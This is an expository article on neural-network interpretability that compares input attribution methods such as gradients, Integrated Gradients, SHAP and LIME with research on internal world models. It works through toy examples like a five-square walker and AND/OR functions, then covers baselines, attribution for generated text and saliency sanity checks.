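# Explaining AI Systems by Attribution and by Their Internal World Models

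## Two questions about one prediction

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do and how they do it. Researchers ask two main questions. The first is what a given output depended on, such as particular words of a prompt, pixels of a photograph, or parts of the network. The answers are *attributions*, scores that divide the credit for an output among these candidates. The second is what the network represents about the situation behind its input. For example, a network trained only on written lists of chess moves may or may not represent where the pieces now stand. If it does, researchers say that it has a *world model*. Both questions apply to the same prediction, and a correct answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

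### Inside a network

A trained network is a function, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write as $f_\theta : X \to Y$ in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The network takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f_\theta(x)$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs on the training examples are good, and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The input is made up of *input features*, which are pixels for an image, columns for a table, and *tokens* (words or fragments of words) for text.

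The computation runs through a series of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its own parameters and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*. They change with each input, while the parameters stay the same.

Most current language models are *transformers*, whose layout matters for explanation. For every token position a transformer keeps a running list of activations, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds two things to it. An *attention* module, made up of several *heads*, moves information between positions. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

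$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0(x)$ encodes the tokens and the terms in brackets are what the two modules of layer $k$ added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put in, although what a late layer adds depends on what the earlier ones left there.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly, can compute its output for any input and can alter any activation. Writing down every step of arithmetic from $x$ to $f(x)$ even gives a complete explanation, a formal proof that the network outputs what it outputs, but people learn little from it. A useful explanation has to leave out nearly all of the arithmetic, and researchers disagree about what to keep.

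### A walker on five squares

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task small enough to work through by hand. A walker starts on square 1 of a row of five. The token R moves it one square right, L moves it one square left, and "stay" leaves it in place. L is illegal on square 1 and R is illegal on square 5; every other move is allowed. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next token in random legal walks of 100 moves, and on the five-square version every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. Suppose, as a slight simplification, that the network takes the moves so far as input and outputs which moves are legal next. It never receives the number of the walker's square.

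The walk RRRR visits squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the walk RRLRRR visits squares 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both end on square 5, so the correct output for both is that L and stay are legal and R is not.

We can crudely test what the prediction "R is illegal" depended on by replacing a single move with stay and running the network again. In RRRR, replacing any one move leaves the walker on square 4, where R is legal. All four moves matter equally, so a method that gives equal credit to equally important moves will give each a quarter.

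In RRLRRR, replacing any one R again leaves the walker on square 4, but replacing the L gives a walk that reaches square 5 a move early and then steps off the end of the row. The rules define no correct output for such a walk, and the network's output is an accident of its training. Many attribution methods replace the moves in every combination. This gives 64 variants of RRLRRR, including the original, and nine are illegal. One runs off the right-hand end, and in the other eight the L comes while the walker is still on square 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes an ongoing dispute over such inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend setting input features independently in almost all cases, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that this tests the model on inputs that never occur in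 the data. Either way, the scores for RRLRRR must be spread over six moves, including an L with no counterpart in RRRR, so the two attributions can look quite different token by token.

Suppose the network computes the walker's square in its activations, and everything it outputs afterwards depends on that square alone. It then treats the two walks identically. Adding L to either walk makes R legal, and then adding R makes R illegal again. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a mapping of this kind, from inputs to states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets stricter conditions, including a check that the model is not a trivial by-product of the data or the task.

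Correct outputs do not establish that a network tracks position. A simpler network could rule out R exactly when the last four moves were all R. It would agree with the position-tracking network on RRRR and on all fifteen walks made by replacing some or all of those moves with stay. Any method that computes its scores only from these sixteen walks must therefore give the two networks identical attributions. But the networks differ on RRLRRR. Because the last four moves are LRRR, the simpler network allows R, which takes the walker off the end. The attribution for RRRR is accurate for both networks but does not reveal this difference.

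The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained were better than this caricature, but their flawless record still left room for doubt. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all have the same legal moves. When they trained the networks a little further on small new tasks about the walker, the networks tended to treat squares with the same legal moves alike, even where the new task distinguished between them.

### One output, the model and the world

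The walker also helps separate three things people may want explained. Someone who asks why R is illegal after RRLRRR wants one output explained. Someone who asks what rule the network follows on all walks wants its general behaviour explained. Someone who asks why no walk gets past square 5 is asking about the row of squares, which would exist even if nobody had trained a network on it.

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) sorts everyday questions into three categories by their target. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the world that produced the data, a question about a model's internal architecture or feature weights concerns the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a single decision. These categories overlap in practice. The paper places SHAP and LIME, two of the most popular attribution methods, among explanations of the model,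 although the scores they produce are for one output at a time.

Confusing the two targets leads to mistakes. The rule "no R after four Rs in a row" describes the simple network fully and faithfully, but it is false of the row of squares. Conversely, perfect knowledge of the squares tells us what the network ought to output, but not what it will output. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that current methods conflate auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon it models. Attribution involves a similar choice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two ways of handling input features that a calculation leaves out, one that respects the correlations in the data and one that breaks them. Using two real datasets, it concludes that neither is right in general, because the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the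 model or about the data.

A world-model claim such as "the network tracks the walker's square" is about the model but uses terms that describe the world. This makes it very informative if true, but also easy to believe too soon, because a researcher who already thinks in squares will be inclined to find them in the network.

### Two research traditions

Researchers studied the internals of neural networks long before the field had a settled name. Barez and colleagues trace this work to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in the 1980s that networks could learn representations spread across many units, and to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed a small network's activations as it processed a sentence word by word. The present division came later, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a division between two questions. As networks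 grew too large to understand by inspection, one line of work focused on why a model had made a particular decision. Another, which gained ground once models began to generalise in more impressive ways, focused on how a model solved a whole class of problems.

Research on explaining particular decisions became the core of *explainable AI*. It produced SHAP, LIME and *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive. These explanations are meant for people such as developers debugging a model, doctors and rejected applicants. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explainability depends on the audience as well as the model, because an explanation has value only if the people who receive it can understand it and act on it.

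Chris Olah coined the term *mechanistic interpretability* to set his work apart from research on saliency methods. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that in 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Doubts about saliency were growing, and Barez and colleagues note that some methods had turned out to be insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain. Olah and his collaborators studied *circuits*, groups of connected components that together carry out a computation. They aimed to reverse engineer a network much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. When they turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had been studying the internals of such models since about 2016, often with *probes*, simple predictors used to estimate a chosen quantity from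 a network's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use, the broadest of which covers the entire field.

The two traditions still differ in what they study most. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, 19% with mechanistic interpretability and 18% with attribution to input features. But when they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% reported using feature attribution. The survey is small, but it suggests that the older methods remain the everyday tools. The traditions also use the word "feature" differently. In explainable AI it usually means an element of the input, whereas in mechanistic work it means a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept.

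Research on attribution and research on world models overlap, though. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for attributing a model's behavior to input features, training data and internal components developed largely separately but use the same techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. A mechanistic interpretability researcher who scores attention heads by their effect on one output is doing attribution.

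### Predicting what nobody has tried

Because these explanations have such different aims, comparing them requires a common standard. One demanding standard is what an explanation lets us predict about the model on inputs we have not tried. Sharkey and colleagues include this in their definition of understanding, which involves using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". By this standard the attribution for RRRR is modest, since at best it summarises sixteen closely related walks. The claim that the network tracks position covers every legal walk, so a single wrong output on any of them would count against it.

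The yardstick can be turned into an experiment. In the design of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a model $M$ gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$, which consists of a passage and a question. The experimenter then changes the question, producing a new input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and asks a predictor $P$ to guess the model's new answer twice, without and with an explanation $e$ of the old one:

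$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}).$$

The explanation's value is measured by how much more accurate the second guess is than the first. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports two studies by Hong and Roth in which a model's own written reasoning helped the predictor substantially more than attributions put into words. It also warns that a predictor which is itself a language model can bypass the explanation, in which case comparing the two guesses no longer measures the explanation's value.

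*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. Given strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as "())(", most networks followed one rule or the other, while a few went by the first symbol. Li and colleagues then examined attention patterns on familiar strings only. Some attention heads picked out positions where more parentheses had been closed than opened, and networks with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings.

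When Li and colleagues disabled the patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, performance on the nesting rule fell for one type of head, as expected, but improved for another. The second type's pattern had predicted the rule even though it hurt performance on it. Li and colleagues accept this and treat prediction as a goal in its own right, whether or not the predictive pattern is a cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, call an explanation faithful only if its steps match the network's intermediate activations, rather than just agreeing with the network on outputs.

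The stricter view has some merit even for someone who cares only about prediction. Li and colleagues could discover which patterns went with which rule because they had 270 sibling networks to compare, and nobody has such a set for a large commercial model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) covered five language tasks and found that internal features that causally contribute to a model's answers predicted whether it would be right more robustly than features that do not, especially on unfamiliar kinds of input. Causal features therefore seem to be the better choice for prediction, though *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still counts detecting failures of generalisation among the significant challenges for current methods.

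## How credit is assigned to inputs

An attribution to input features begins with a model $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and one number to explain, such as the score a classifier gives to the label "dog". It ends with a score $\phi_i$ for each feature. Two very small functions bring out most of the differences between the methods in common use:

$$\text{AND}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad \text{OR}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2.$$

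For inputs of 0 and 1, these are the logical functions AND and OR. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR outputs 1 when at least one of them is. The formulas also give outputs for values between 0 and 1, which some methods need. At $(1,1)$ both functions output 1, but changing just one input to 0 lowers AND to 0 and leaves OR at 1.

### Following the slope

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

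$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and the other features stay fixed, and it needs no baseline. For AND, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(1,1)$ at our input. For OR, it is $(1 - x_2, 1 - x_1)$, which is $(0,0)$ at the same input.

These scores happen to match what we saw when we set one input to 0, but a slope describes only very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the only input that could have raised the output.

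Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up slopes along a route. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, computing the gradient at each step. The average slope for each feature, multiplied by the distance that the feature travelled, is its score:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

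This measures how much of the change in output comes through feature $i$ when all features move together from the baseline to the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough. In the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature moves a distance of 2, so its score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in output.

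With baseline $(0,0)$, the route runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for each input is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR. Both slopes average to 1/2, so both functions receive the attribution $(1/2, 1/2)$.

### Switching features on

Lloyd Shapley proposed the *Shapley value* in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. To apply it to a model, we start with every feature absent, switch the features on one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The score of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the formula is

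$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, an absent input is set to 0. When the inputs are added one at a time, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the second input for AND and at the first for OR, and that input gets all the credit for that order. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging over them again gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for both functions.

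Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients assigns it all the credit, $(1, 0)$. Changing either input alone from its baseline value leaves the minimum at 0, so the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems right, because only $x_1$ limits the output near the actual input, but neither input could have raised the output from 0 alone.

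*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a version of this calculation for machine learning, called *SHAP*. Its baseline is usually a distribution, such as the training data, and it measures how each feature moved an output away from the model's average output. The exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software therefore samples feature orders or sets, or uses the structure of particular models such as decision trees.

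### Fitting a simpler model

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the model near one input with something people can read. It first divides the input into units, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A *mask* $z'$ records with ones and zeros which units are present. LIME generates many masks at random, runs the model on each altered input $z$, and gives more weight to inputs close to the original. It then fits a simple surrogate $g$ by minimising

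$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big).$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. If $g$ is a weighted sum of the units, its weights are the attributions, and they describe the short weighted sum that best approximates the model around this input. LIME's baseline is whatever replaces an absent unit, such as a grey patch.

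For AND and OR, we can fit $g(z') = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z'_1 + \phi_2 z'_2$ to all four masks without a penalty. If the masks count equally, both functions get weights of $(1/2, 1/2)$. As the neighbourhood width $\sigma$ shrinks, the mask with both inputs absent counts for less relative to the others, and the weights approach $(1,1)$ for AND and $(0,0)$ for OR. So whether LIME separates the two functions can depend on $\sigma$, which readers of an explanation rarely see.

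Even a rough surrogate can reveal that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But this kind of explanation cannot account for some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain why.

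Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if it has no penalty and weights the masks in a particular way. The mask that keeps every input and the mask that removes every input get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both. For both AND and OR, this regression always gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

### Completeness and linearity

An attribution is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. With $\mu$ as the baseline distribution, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write this as

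$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

A single baseline $x'$ is the special case in which $\mu$ puts all its weight on one point. Shapley values are complete because, in every order, the changes from the switches add up to the whole change. Integrated Gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference between the outputs at its ends. The gradient is not complete, because its scores sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, though both outputs rose by 1. LIME is not complete in general either, and the equally weighted surrogate for AND predicts 3/4 at $(1,1)$.

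Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original statement of the result for Integrated Gradients was too broad. The result holds if, for instance, the model has a continuous gradient everywhere. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where its inputs are equal. They are equal all along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so there is no gradient to add up.

*Linearity* has two meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to combinations of models, requiring the attribution for $a f_1 + b f_2$ to be $a$ times the attribution for $f_1$ plus $b$ times that for $f_2$. This explains why AND and OR have the same attribution. OR is $x_1 + x_2$ minus AND, and AND's attribution is $(1/2,1/2)$, so OR's must be $(1,1) - (1/2,1/2) = (1/2,1/2)$.

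Bilodeau and colleagues, who prove limits on what complete and linear methods can reveal, define linearity for models without interactions. If $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ must get the same score as it would from $f_j$ alone. With completeness, that score must be $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ on the baseline. Methods with both properties can therefore give different scores only for models whose features interact, as they do in nearly every neural network.

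Researchers have also tried to single out one correct method by listing properties it should have. Lundberg and Lee require completeness, a zero score for absent features, and *consistency*, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present. Once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets these requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that earlier work found counterexamples to the first uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and they supply four other sets of properties, each of which singles it out within a class of methods. These proofs clarify what a user commits to, but they can't settle which method to use, because each method is unique only relative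 to its own list of properties. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients still give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

AND and OR differ in how their inputs combine, which one score per input cannot show. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, which measures how the slope for one input changes with the other, is $+1$ for AND and $-1$ for OR. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that score pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans, because single tokens may not be enough to explain a model. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives but include them in a single score per token. They report that HETA outperforms existing methods on language models, both in faithfulness to the model and in agreement with human annotations. Including the interactions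 may improve the ranking of tokens, but the scores still don't show which tokens acted together.

### Changing the baseline

So far, the baseline for AND and OR has been $(0,0)$. If we compare $(1,1)$ with $(1,0)$ instead, the first input doesn't change, so it gets no credit. For AND, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the second input gets all the credit. For OR, the output is 1 in both cases, so neither input gets credit. We can also treat all four combinations of 0 and 1 as equally likely baselines and average the results.

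| Method and baseline | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, no baseline | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Drop in output when one input is set to 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, average over four baselines | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/8, 1/8) |

All of these numbers are correct, because the baseline is part of the question. Similarly, the meaning of "why did you take the train?" depends on whether the person asking expected you to drive or to stay at home.

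A poor baseline can still make the comparison a strange one. With a black image as the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients gives the black parts of a photograph no credit, even if the photograph shows a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended black because it conveys an absence of objects and gives cleaner visualizations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. Its more general advice is easier to accept: researchers should state their baseline, and dependence on it is a fault only if they hide it or present the scores as the only possible ones.

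### Removing a feature and replacing it

Most networks cannot run with a piece of their input missing. "Removing" a feature usually means putting something else in its place, and the choice of substitute matters as much as the formula. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses the average output given the known features,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

so the substitutes are values that plausibly go with the rest of the input. Such averages are hard to estimate. In their experiments Lundberg and Lee treated the features as independent and drew the substitutes without regard to the rest, and most SHAP software does the same. The two versions belong to the dispute about impossible inputs that came up with the walker.

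Independent and plausible substitutes can give very different scores. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, but in the data the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 otherwise. We want to explain why the output at $(1,1)$ is 1 when the average is 1/2. With independent substitutes the scores are $(1/2, 0)$, which correctly gives $x_2$ no credit, although the calculation runs the model on inputs such as $(1,0)$ that never occur. With plausible substitutes, learning either input is enough to predict an output of 1, so the scores are $(1/4, 1/4)$, and half of the credit goes to an input that the model ignores.

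Plausible substitutes can also hide a function's dependence on an input. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, the only plausible replacement for $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ is 1. The replacement then leaves the output unchanged, even for AND, which depends on $x_1$.

Attribution for language models also requires choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero vector as the baseline for a word, though they acknowledged that it corresponds to no valid input. They accepted it because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Other methods replace the word with a likely one, which keeps the text natural, but the replacement may well be the original word, as with "of" in "the capital of France is". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases a token's score on the probability of the whole response without the information from that token.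 This probability requires further calculation because language models condition each prediction on all the tokens before it.

### Credit and cause

When a researcher replaces an input and runs the model again, the change in output measures the input's causal effect on the model, not on what the model predicts. Pushing up a barometer's needle, for example, may change a forecast but not the weather. The model may have learned that two things are correlated even though neither causes the other, and an attribution reflects the model's use of that correlation.

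An attribution also differs from the effect of changing an input. In a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Imagine a credit model that adds three points for each year in a job. An applicant with exactly the average number of years gets a score of 0 for that feature, though one more year would add three points. And if the applicant really did stay another year, their income and savings would probably change as well, and the model would receive different values for those too. Whether the applicant would then be more likely to repay is a further question, which only knowledge of the world can answer.

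*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that published applied papers have mistakenly read $\phi_i$ as the effect of adding one unit to a feature and taken a higher score to mean that the feature matters more in the underlying phenomenon. Both readings need assumptions about how the data arose, and an attribution method does not supply them.

### Attributing generated text

A classifier produces one output for one input. A typical language model produces a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. To get the probability of a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written:

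$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}).$$

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for later tokens. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the researcher states five things: the model score to explain, what stays fixed, the output being studied, the process that generated it, and the features that can receive credit.

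Even for a single token, the attributions depend on whether a researcher explains the token's *logit* (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions and compared the prompt-token rankings from the three scores. The rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Probability and log-probability can give different rankings even though their gradients rank the tokens identically at any one point. The ratio between the gradients changes along the route from the baseline, so the two integrals weight parts of the route differently.

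Attribution also requires choosing which units of text receive credit. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, notes that a model may receive "spending" as two tokens, "sp" and "ending". Replacing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city can produce the name of a city that does not exist. The library therefore lets users group tokens into units such as names or sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) presents a method that scores paragraphs or sentences before phrases and words, which also reduces the computation needed for long documents.

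Grouping tokens into words can change how much credit a word gets. Suppose an output is 1 if the tokens "sp", "ending" and one other are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so "spending" gets 2/3 in total. If we treat "spending" as one unit, it gets 1/2, which means that its apparent importance can depend on whether the tokeniser happens to split it.

The hardest choice is how to credit text the model wrote itself. Nguyen uses the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the response "Le chien est noir." The words "Le chien est" help the model predict that an adjective comes next, so they should get credit for "noir" if the question is what made that token likely. But an explanation of where the meaning of "noir" came from should credit "black".

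In the experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question. The system prompt got 10%, and tokens that mark the format of the conversation got the rest. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the earlier tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63. This is a change of baseline, like the move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ in the AND example. The earlier tokens keep their real values throughout, so they get zero credit, and the prompt gets credit for whatever change remains.

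Holding the earlier generated text fixed ignores the prompt's influence on that text. If a model solves a sum in steps, the final answer may depend on the prompt almost entirely through the intermediate results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit for each generated token back to the tokens that produced it. (Their graph connects tokens, but other researchers use "attribution graph" for diagrams of a network's internal features.) They set negative scores to zero and scale the remaining scores so that the influences on each token sum to 1. Suppose the model first writes a token $c$ that depends only on prompt token $a$, and then a token $d$ that depends 80% on $c$ and 20% on prompt token $b$. Counting only direct influence from the prompt would give $a$ no credit for $d$. Passing the credit back through $c$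 gives $a$ 80% and $b$ 20%.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They measured what share of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit, and their procedure beat the direct one in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. On the smallest model, the share rose from 0.24 to 0.42 when the underlying method deleted sentences, but with Integrated Gradients on another model it fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure also assumes that a good explanation spreads credit evenly over the sentences a person would need, though the model may not have used them evenly. Their deletion test is better evidence for the procedure. In every comparison they report, deleting the prompt sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the original response faster than deleting those the direct procedure ranked highest.

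Both approaches score a response that already exists. Neither shows what the model would have written from a different prompt. Finding that out requires running the model again, because one changed word early in a response can alter everything after it.

*Diffusion language models* start from a sequence of blanks or noise and refine it over many steps, rather than writing from left to right, so there is no single next token to explain. If the output is "Paris", an explanation could identify which words of the prompt led to it, or at which step the answer became stable. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines these two questions by computing an attribution to the prompt at every step. Its baseline masks the prompt and keeps the partly generated text fixed.

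The design of a network can also undermine completeness. Nguyen's main test model was a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. As the input moves from the baseline to its real value, the router sometimes switches experts and the output jumps. Gradients do not capture these jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. The typical gap was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200 steps. Fixing the choice of experts in advance reduced the 200-step gap to 17%. The scores computed without that fix were still useful for ranking tokens. For 91% of the generated tokens tested, deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the model's score for its answer faster than deleting them at random.

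## What an input attribution lets one conclude

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and an attribution gives the applicant's income a large negative score. The applicant will probably conclude that a higher income would have helped. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The score measures how much income contributed to this output.
2. A large contribution means that the output depends on income for applicants close to this one.
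3. Raising the applicant's income would therefore raise the output.

People reason from small scores in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. All three steps can fail, for different reasons.

### Does the score depend on the model?

For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the first step is true by definition, as long as "contributed" means "contributed relative to this baseline". Some saliency methods have no such definition. Guided backpropagation, for example, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. This gives cleaner pictures, but only an experiment can show whether they reflect what the network has learned.

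In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such experiments. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps being compared look the same, they can't help anyone debug the network.

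When the network's parameters were randomized, plain gradient maps changed substantially, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Each score depends on the pixel's distance from the baseline, so some of the picture shows through regardless of what the network computes, and this alone can make a map look sensible.

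Later work made the tests harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the images in these experiments mostly show a single object in the centre. A trained network should respond to that object and an untrained one may too, so similar maps from the two networks may both be right. They built tasks in which the right map was known. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. With a network trained on this task, both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso. With an untrained network, they highlighted both photographs, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

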